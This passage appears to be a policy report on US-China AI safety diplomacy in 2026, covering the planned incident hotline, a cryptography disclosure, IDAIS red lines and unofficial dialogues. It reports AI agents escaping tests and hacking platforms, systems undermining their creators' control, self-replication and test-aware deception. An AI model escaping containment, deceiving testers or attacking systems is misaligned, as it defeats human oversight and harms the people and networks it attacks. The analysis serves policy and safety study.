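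"Minimum guardrails" is Trump's phrase, from an interview with NBC the same day. He said that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and that "we think" minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The phrase therefore doesn't refer to any particular test, limit or banned use, although BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which quotes these remarks, treats it as something the leaders had settled. Trump also rejected strong regulation of AI that day, which Euronews contrasted with Xi's position in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

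On 20 November, back in the United States, Bessent announced a more concrete agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If China confirmed this, it would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all weapons. However, the Chinese account of the meeting contains no such pledge, and Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview, first covering "any military decisions" and then only the launch of a "major military operation". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone would break the first version but probably not the second.

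It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the next round as due that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session. Officials might count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, but it had little substance if Trump is right that the two did not get as far as definitions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

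### How a warning would travel

The incident channel is meant to keep Beijing from mistaking an accident involving American AI for an American government operation. For example, an American company's AI agents might escape from a test and begin breaking into a cloud provider in Hangzhou. Something similar has already happened inside the United States. Lim and Kok write that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI.

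Before a government can use a hotline, someone has to notice the problem. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor what its agents are doing. With an open-weight model, no one may be monitoring, because the developer receives no records from other people's copies, so the first sign is likely to come from the victim. Either way, a company has the information first, and the government has to get it quickly. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. A California law that took effect two months later gives large AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is too slow for a hotline. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says the absence of private companies is a key gap in the proposal.

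The government then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The channel fills with routine hacking if the threshold is too low and goes unused if it is too high. The only public indications of the threshold are Bessent's word "serious" and his earlier reference to national security. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, and it was still unclear in mid-November. In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, also asks which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It argues that the two sides cannot coordinate on anything else until they agree on that.

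One possible threshold for reporting is whether the harm has crossed the border or probably will. A government has a strong reason to report such a case, since the other side will find out anyway and may misread it. It has much less reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, because the report would reveal to its rival how capable the laboratory's model is.

The public statements do not name staff for the channel or set out what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. That is simple enough for a closed model, but if criminals in a third country use a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack an American hospital, it's hard to say whether China is responsible for sending a warning, or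 how it would know about the attack.

The warning in the Hangzhou case could be short. It would give the time of the escape, the kind of system the agents were attacking, the network addresses they were using, whether the company had stopped them, and a telephone number. The most important line would be that the US government had not ordered the attack. The Americans could send all of this without disclosing the model's weights, its training methods or even its name. If the model had copied its weights onto Chinese servers, they could add a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Technicians in Hangzhou could use the hash to find exact copies, but nobody could reconstruct the weights from it.

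The United States and China already accept a similar arrangement for nuclear power. Both have joined the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, drawn up after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It obliges a country to warn others when an accident could send significant radiation across a border. The warning must include the time and place, the facility, the presumed cause, the general character of the release and the weather, which neighbours need to protect people. A country can provide this information without sharing a reactor design. The convention covers a defined event, a release of radioactive material, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

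Finally, the receiver has to answer the call, believe the message and act on it. The record is poor. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct line for 15 years. Better equipment would not have helped. Chinese leaders seem to have chosen not to talk, either because they had not yet settled on a position or because they did not want to reward the Americans with a conversation.

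An AI channel might work somewhat better if technicians used it for small matters as well as political crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. 玉渊谭天 adds deadlines, a list of what to share and consequences for failing to report. The two governments have published none of these. They have publicly agreed that there should be a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

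### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A real case arose within weeks, on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they say they told the US government first. They do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The US government briefed Britain. The news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

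It is not publicly known whether anyone told China before the announcement. The September agreement did not clearly require this, because the channel is for "incidents" and researchers had made a discovery, with no model having escaped or attacked anyone. If the two governments read "incidents" narrowly, the channel will not cover findings like this one, which could matter to more people than most accidents.

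American officials would also have had a motive to stay quiet, because intelligence agencies may be able to exploit a weak algorithm for as long as the other side keeps using it. But American companies do business with Chinese banks, and a criminal who found the same weakness could harm both countries. The case for a warning gets stronger as the discovery gets easier to repeat, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind American ones.

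The public statement is a warning that leaves out weights and methods, and it is still useful, because anyone responsible for a bank's computers now knows to hurry the move to post-quantum cryptography. But it also leaves out the names of the algorithms, which matters much more to the reader than the missing methods, because a bank cannot tell which of its systems to repair first. China has an extra difficulty. It has its own national algorithms and is developing its own post-quantum standards, so it cannot judge whether its systems are safe from an assurance about the American ones. A private warning could name the affected algorithms in one sentence, but Chinese laboratories would then also know where to point their own models, which is presumably why the companies left the names out.

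China might also not have believed the claim. The British agency could vouch for the discovery because the Americans had briefed it, but China would have had to take it largely on trust. China could, however, have taken into account that both American companies brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would be an odd thing to do for a bluff.

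### Who sits across the table

The Geneva problem remains, although the two delegations match better in rank in 2026, since Bessent and He Lifeng both report to their presidents and meet regularly about trade. Neither the US Treasury nor a vice-premier's office tests AI models. Much of the American government's technical knowledge is in CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, and in the intelligence agencies and national laboratories. In China, the Cyberspace Administration reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public, and the ministries for industry, science and public security also have responsibilities for AI. China's own AI safety body is not a simple counterpart to CAISI.

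As a result, an American official who wants to discuss how to test a model for help with bioweapons has no obvious counterpart to contact. A Chinese official who asks what American companies must do before releasing a model has a similar difficulty, because the United States has no federal regulator that approves models. Each side can easily mistake the other's lack of a clear authority for evasion.

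The mismatch is probably tolerable for the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications about missile launches and other military matters. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. The arrangement works because each side knows which office will answer and what form the messages take. Technical talks are harder to run this way. Two trade negotiators can agree that loss of control is serious, but they can't work out how to measure it. Unless they give that job to a standing group of specialists, the dialogue may never go beyond exchanging views.

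### What the talks are for

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, favour an exchange of best practices, which is close to what Bessent described in November. Each side would explain how it tests models, what it does when a test goes badly and how it keeps people in charge of automated systems. Such talks are easy to start and don't require either side to give the other access to its models. But officials might only read out documents that are already on their websites. Governments are also least willing to tell a rival about the most valuable practices, such as how to test for biological or cyber capabilities.

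Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, emphasises parallel domestic action, in which each government makes its own companies take precautions and the talks help each see what the other is doing. A country can do this for its own sake, without first negotiating a treaty. Abiri similarly argues that the next topic worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. 玉渊谭天 reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, expects federal cooperation to be slow and thinks California could go first.

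Parallel action works well only for cheap precautions, because companies will resist expensive ones unless their foreign competitors take them too. The American half of the plan currently depends on a president who opposes strong regulation, though he might accept testing rules if officials presented them as a national security measure.

Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology policy, puts crisis management first. The channel and the planned memorandum between the two militaries both belong to this approach. Sun makes the best argument for it, that the two countries don't need to trust each other, only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things. This approach requires the least of both sides, and it is the only one under which they have formally agreed to build anything. It also does the least to prevent accidents. A perfect hotline would have let Washington explain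 the Hangzhou attack within the hour, but it would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, focuses on limits to AI development itself, which the talks would have to produce if some systems are too dangerous to build. This is the only one of the four approaches aimed directly at the worst outcomes, and it is also the furthest from anything the governments have accepted. Limits would need verification, since a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead. The United States would also give up some of its lead, while China would risk locking itself into second place. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

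Governments could pursue all four at once, but the order matters because crisis management and best practices can begin now and would produce some of the shared definitions that limits would need. 玉渊谭天 similarly argues that without incident reports, there will be no cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Still, years of friendly exchanges about testing could give both governments an excuse to put off the harder question of limits, and AI may be advancing too quickly to allow that delay.

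### Should export controls be on the agenda?

Many Americans who support the talks want to keep export controls out of them. They worry that China would trade safety cooperation for concessions, agreeing to answer the hotline if the United States relaxed its restrictions on chips. The Geneva meeting gave some support to this fear, because the Chinese delegation used a discussion of AI risk to complain about those restrictions. There is also disagreement about the controls themselves. Bessent told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. An official who believes this regards the controls as a safety measure and would not give them up in exchange for a dialogue.

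One reply is that the separation is artificial. The first AI exchange of 2026 took place inside trade talks, and the American who led it also speaks for the administration on chips. Chinese officials see the controls as the clearest evidence of what the United States wants. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the competition. Beijing may see an invitation to discuss shared risks, but not the policy that worries it most, as a request to accept second place.

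A narrower reply seems stronger. Some export rules directly obstruct safety work by leaving researchers unsure whether they may send unpublished test code or a file of internal activations across the border. The two governments could agree to exempt that material without changing the rules on chips. China's draft catalogue already offers automatic licences for some joint research, and the Commerce Department could issue something similar. Keeping export rules off the agenda entirely would rule out this modest, useful bargain as well as the larger one.

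The events of November offer some evidence that the talks can continue without a deal on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The summit went ahead, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI risk. Continued talks are a low standard for success, though, and neither side announced any new detail about the incident channel in Shenzhen. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chip dispute held it up or officials had not done the work.

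## What do unofficial meetings of scientists and former officials achieve?

American and Chinese experts were discussing the dangers of AI years before their governments agreed to do so. One series of meetings between them has run since 2019, and another has brought leading computer scientists together five times since 2023. Participants don't exchange models and can't commit a government or a company to anything, but they can agree on a description of the dangers and suggest what to do about them. Similar ideas sometimes appear later in official documents, though it is hard to show that they came from the meetings.

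### Who runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings.

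The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but the dialogues' home page doesn't list its donors. Silicon UK reported in 2024 that a Berkeley non-profit supported the series. Host institutions presumably cover some of the cost. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the Venice meeting in its own building, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. The laboratory has state backing and trains its own models, so the rule against corporate laboratory money doesn't exclude every organisation with a stake in the outcome.

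Most of those who attend are professors. About 20 people signed the first statement, only four of them from Chinese institutions, but Chinese participants were the majority at the second meeting, in Beijing. The signatories that IDAIS lists also include company staff. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. A few signatories work for governments, so by a strict definition some of the dialogues were Track 1.5. An official from Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute that advises on AI policy and standards, signed in Shanghai.

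In Beijing and Venice, participants turned the first day's discussion into a consensus statement and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second day. In London in 2026, participants drafted and signed the statement during a three-day conference, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The London statement is well over a thousand words long and covers topics from identity checks to DNA synthesis, so the organisers presumably arrived with a draft. The organisers publish only the final text, so outsiders can't see what either side refused to sign. Participants sign under their job titles, but their signatures don't bind their employers.

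### Five statements

The first group met near Oxford and published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS (2023) asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. It also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a "red line", and of all its copies, but didn't define the red lines.

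They did so in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** an AI system must not be capable of copying itself, or making itself better, unless people expressly agree to this and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
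- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. This helps regulators, who can test for an ability before release. But the statement sets no thresholds. Kimi K3 occasionally completed a simulated attack on an undefended network, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it was "able" to attack a real one. The words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" are similarly vague, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

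The Beijing group also wanted to limit world market access to countries whose AI rules passed an international audit, and to make developers prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" about safety and the red lines, Silicon UK reported.

Participants at the Venice meeting in September 2024 discussed the institutions needed to enforce these proposals. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their recommendations in full. States would set up an international body to bring together their AI safety authorities. Developers would watch for early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which a model might be approaching a red line. Above those thresholds, they would have to submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm. The signatories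 also called for funding for verification research, so that states could eventually check each other's claims.

The Venice meeting added detail, but the Oxford statement had already described AI safety as a global public good ten months earlier. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, therefore oversells the result a little when he calls it the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good.

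The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception by *misaligned* systems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. The Shanghai claim is weaker than saying a system has crossed the Beijing line on deception, because a system can occasionally undermine a safety measure without consistently fooling anyone.

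In response, the group asked developers to test their models thoroughly and monitor them before and after release. It asked countries to agree on red lines for which others can verify compliance, with an international body to coordinate. It also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't depend on measures added afterwards.

The fifth meeting, in London on 17–19 April 2026, focused more on attacks by criminals and terrorists than on loss of control. The statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) predicts that within a year people with minimal resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The signatories wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers.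 They also wanted a legal compact setting thresholds that would trigger testing before release and delay the release if necessary. On biology, they asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

Two of these requests would be awkward to carry out. Delays matter most for open-weight models, as the signatories acknowledged, and the strongest of those are Chinese. The signatories also asked developers to give "validated defenders" early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, but did not address whether an American company could validate a Chinese bank. That same month, Anthropic had announced its Glasswing programme, which includes no Chinese institution.

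The London statement is the closest of the five to what the two governments say they want, since both worry about private attackers and can oppose them without giving up anything of their own. It would also do the least to restrain the developers of the most powerful systems.

### Other unofficial meetings

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the longest-standing series of unofficial meetings on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the first rounds. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three day-long sessions on military systems, held in Beijing, in Munich and online. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial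 Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the meetings. The two teams publish glossaries and reports but no record of who said what.

Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment (an American think tank), two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025. The discussion is not public, and it was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Scott Singer of Carnegie also convenes Track 2 meetings between American and Chinese experts. In the week of the Beijing summit in May, Singer (2026) argued that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy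 between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

Meetings with AI companies are the most secretive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, but the meetings became public only when the Financial Times reported them the following January, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and that a mediation group better known for its work in the Middle East led the talks. The talks therefore included engineers who could describe American safety practice from the inside, but nobody who could do the same for the large Chinese developers.

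Other exchanges are narrower. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association signed a joint statement on biosecurity and AI as organisations, whereas the scientists at IDAIS signed as individuals. In May 2024, experts with close ties to both governments met in Thailand at about the time of the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 by two former American officials and a researcher, who went to argue that both countries should worry about losing control of AI.

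### What they can exchange without models

The first thing these meetings achieve is a better understanding of the other side's vocabulary, which negotiators need. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who promises to improve AI 安全 may have hackers, accidents or political stability in mind. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams dealt with such problems by writing parallel glossaries, one by each side. China Daily reported that Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who came to lead the American team, called the result a "shared glossary". But Brookings explains that the point was for each side to know precisely what the other meant, and the teams didn't have to agree on a single definition for that.

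Translation can go wrong even among people who agree. The English text of the London statement says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The mismatch has no practical effect because the figures are rhetorical, but a similar error in the reporting threshold for an incident channel would matter a good deal.

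Participants can also compare descriptions of a threat and ways to spot it. Kelly and colleagues presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts list in advance the observable signs of a coming crisis and then watch for them. A Chinese laboratory could apply such a list to its own systems without telling anyone what it found. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposed that technical exchanges cover models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build a closed environment that a model can't escape. Engineers can explain much of this without sharing a model. But if the two sides disagree about whether a particular closed model deceives its testers, they can't settle the question at a meeting without the model.

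These meetings also produce draft text. R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, says officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes Track 2 as a place to try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". No minister has to withdraw a proposal that is poorly received. Officials can also adopt proposals without crediting anyone, which makes the influence of these meetings very hard to trace.

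Finally, participants get to know each other, which could help in a crisis. If the official line went unanswered, as has happened before, a former American official might phone a former Chinese vice-minister he knows from these meetings and ask her to pass on a message, though she would have no authority to reply for her government. No one is publicly known to have used such a contact in an AI emergency, so this benefit is plausible but untested.

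### Did anyone in power take up their ideas?

China's official language about keeping AI under human control appeared before the first IDAIS statement, which counts against the idea that the dialogues produced it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute, quotes a Chinese statement about keeping the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said this to the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the IDAIS statement from Oxford. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to become more controllable, also came out some days before the IDAIS statement. Chinese scientists may have brought this language to the dialogues rather than taken it home from them.

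A second case offers only weak evidence that these meetings influence policy. The Venice group asked states to work towards recognising each other's safety frameworks. Ten months later, on 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference, a state-backed event in Shanghai, issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced. By Concordia AI's account, the plan proposes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. The Shanghai dialogue had ended only the day before, far too late for its statement to have shaped the plan. The Venice statement could have, but "mutual recognition" is a stock phrase of trade diplomacy, so Chinese officials had little need to take it from the Venice group.

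The most suggestive example of unofficial meetings influencing policy is the incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026. The Venice statement had called for incident reporting and contingency plans. Tsinghua's security centre then co-hosted the 2025 Shanghai workshop on crisis coordination. The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, proposed stronger communication channels for major AI incidents in an essay written before the May 2026 summit. These discussions may well have made the idea familiar in Beijing before Bessent proposed it.

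But governments have been setting up hotlines since 1963, and in 2026 both countries had new reasons to want one. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials in both countries grew more worried after Mythos was released in April. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. These events would have pushed officials and scientists in the same direction even if the two groups had never spoken. Evidence that the forums made the difference would be an official saying so, or distinctive wording that passed from a forum's text into the agreement, but neither has appeared in public.

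There is also some evidence that any groundwork laid in the unofficial dialogues did not reach the official delegations. China-US Focus credits the dialogues with laying an important foundation for official ones. But when the official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, more than four years after the Brookings–Tsinghua series began, the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the series, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic".

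The meetings' influence on companies and laboratories is easier to see. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from AI, built around red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers most of the dangers on the Beijing list, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The laboratory used the framework to test 18 models, and this is the best example of the meetings' language being put into practice. But American companies had published similar frameworks since 2023, and the Venice group said it was building on them, so the laboratory could have borrowed the idea directly from those companies.

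Zhipu provides weaker evidence that these meetings have an effect. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May it became the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The company may have signed the commitments because of the Beijing dialogue. But the British and Korean governments were recruiting companies to sign, and most of the other signatories had sent nobody to the dialogue.

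Some companies and institutes have acted contrary to statements soon after their staff signed them. CAICT's two signatories endorsed verifiable red lines in Shanghai. The next day, the institute released updated voluntary commitments for Chinese companies that mention risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. Bowman, of Anthropic, signed a call for international cooperation the same week, and about six weeks later the company extended its ban on Chinese users to foreign companies under Chinese ownership. Neither employer had promised anything.

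### The comparison with Pugwash

Supporters of these meetings often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels credits the conferences with contributing to several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

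The nuclear test ban talks show what such meetings can achieve and where their influence ends. The United States wanted inspectors to check that the Soviet Union wasn't testing bombs underground, and the Soviets feared that the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on Soviet territory, with no foreigners needed to run them. Khrushchev accepted the idea in principle a few months later. But the governments couldn't agree on how many inspections there should be in addition to the detectors, and the treaty they signed in 1963 neither banned underground tests nor used the detectors.

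IDAIS has much in common with Pugwash. Its participants are eminent, the two countries are rivals, and the Venice group's interest in verification resembles the search for a sealed detector. But governments owned nuclear weapons, and many of the Pugwash scientists had worked on them or advised the people who controlled them. Companies build frontier AI, and Edelman similarly says that no state has a monopoly on it. Even if a scientist persuades a minister, the minister may not be able to persuade the companies.

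In 1957, nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but AI researchers still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. IDAIS mostly gathers people who take that risk seriously, and the circle is fairly small. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a separate agenda for safety research, lists all four IDAIS conveners on its steering committee. Agreement between an American and a Chinese scientist in this circle is therefore weaker evidence of opinion in the two countries than it seems. Gardels's description of "disinterested scientists" also does not fit well, because some signatories have money at stake. One was running an AI company, and another advised xAI.

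The timescales also differ. Pugwash had been meeting for six years when the first of those treaties was signed, and for fifteen when the missile treaty was. The London group expected small groups to be able to mount some state-level cyberattacks within a year. Even if everything Gardels says about Pugwash is right, a process that takes six years to produce a partial agreement would be too slow.

### Objections

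Many officials think the participants lack power, and the evidence from September 2026 supports them. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", even after five statements that all had prominent Chinese signatories. Unofficial meetings also can't give Chinese institutions their leaders' approval. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at a discussion there in October, reported by China Daily, that official dialogue matters because it gives those institutions a "green light from the top".

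The scientists do have access to senior officials in China. They presented the red lines to officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, met a vice-minister and the city's party secretary, a member of the 24-person Politburo. Access to Washington looks weaker. None of the five dialogues has taken place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts describe no comparable session with American officials. If the aim is to influence both governments, improving access to Washington is an obvious step.

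It is also doubtful that Chinese participants can speak freely. Most work for state universities or institutes, and a former vice-minister will know the official position very well. This may make their signatures more informative, since Beijing has presumably decided that it can accept the text. But in that case the statement shows what the government already tolerates, and its supporters can't also present it as independent scientists changing the government's mind.

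The Chinese scientists seem to do more than repeat the official line. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a statement supporting legally binding release delays, especially for open-weight models, while Chinese companies were building their reputation on publishing weights quickly. Moonshot was still doing so in November. So the signatories probably had some freedom to disagree with industry practice, but not enough influence to change it.

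Signing a statement requires very little of the signatories. The Oxford and Beijing groups asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and no leading developer has announced that it does. Nobody checks whether signatories argue for this at work. The best argument for the statements is that some of their text has been specific enough for others to test. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves without human help, and presented this as crossing a red line. Pan signed the Shanghai statement the following summer. Critics disputed how much the experiment proved, which they could not have done if the red line had been as vague as "AI should be safe".

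Unofficial meetings also raise worries about spying and propaganda. In 1961, the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a report that treated the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Today some Americans give intelligence gathering as a reason to attend talks. At an event Chow reported on, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was speaking of official dialogue, but readers in Beijing would probably assume that visiting professors serve the same purpose.

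Both sides will learn something they can use, and the organisers can only limit what it is. *Topics for track IIs*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends subjects that would do little to make anyone's models more capable, such as detecting anomalous behaviour. Employees of frontier laboratories are probably more likely to give something away over dinner than in the prepared sessions. A Chinese operation to persuade Americans to slow down would be inconsistent with Chinese state media's description of the slowdown proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Chinese participants might more plausibly use the meetings to argue against export controls, an argument American officials already hear from Chinese diplomats.

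## How do Chinese scientists contribute to international AI safety reports?

Chinese scientists contribute to the two main international scientific reports on AI risks. These reports set out what researchers know and where they disagree, so that officials in Washington and Beijing can at least argue from the same evidence. They have a more modest aim than the unofficial dialogues, which ask governments to act. Every full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in 2024, has had four contributors from mainland Chinese institutions, mostly as advisers. The other report, the first from a United Nations panel with two Chinese members, was published in July 2026. The American government supported the early editions of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, and it voted against the UN panel.

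### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report began in November 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the four conveners of IDAIS, to chair it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

A team of just over 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations; to senior advisers, mostly prominent academics; and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

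The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The government nominees only give technical feedback. The US and Chinese governments therefore can't remove sentences from the report and don't have to endorse any of them, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI report also makes no policy recommendations, which presumably helps governments with very different views on regulation to take part.

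The British government's published procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow the report to include dissenting views. The first edition had a section for "differing views". A Chinese nominee who objected to a passage could therefore ask the writers to print the objection. Nominees are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries after publication.

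### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

Bengio and 74 other experts prepared the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) for the Seoul summit in May 2024. It covers only *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The experts disagreed about how fast these systems would improve. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

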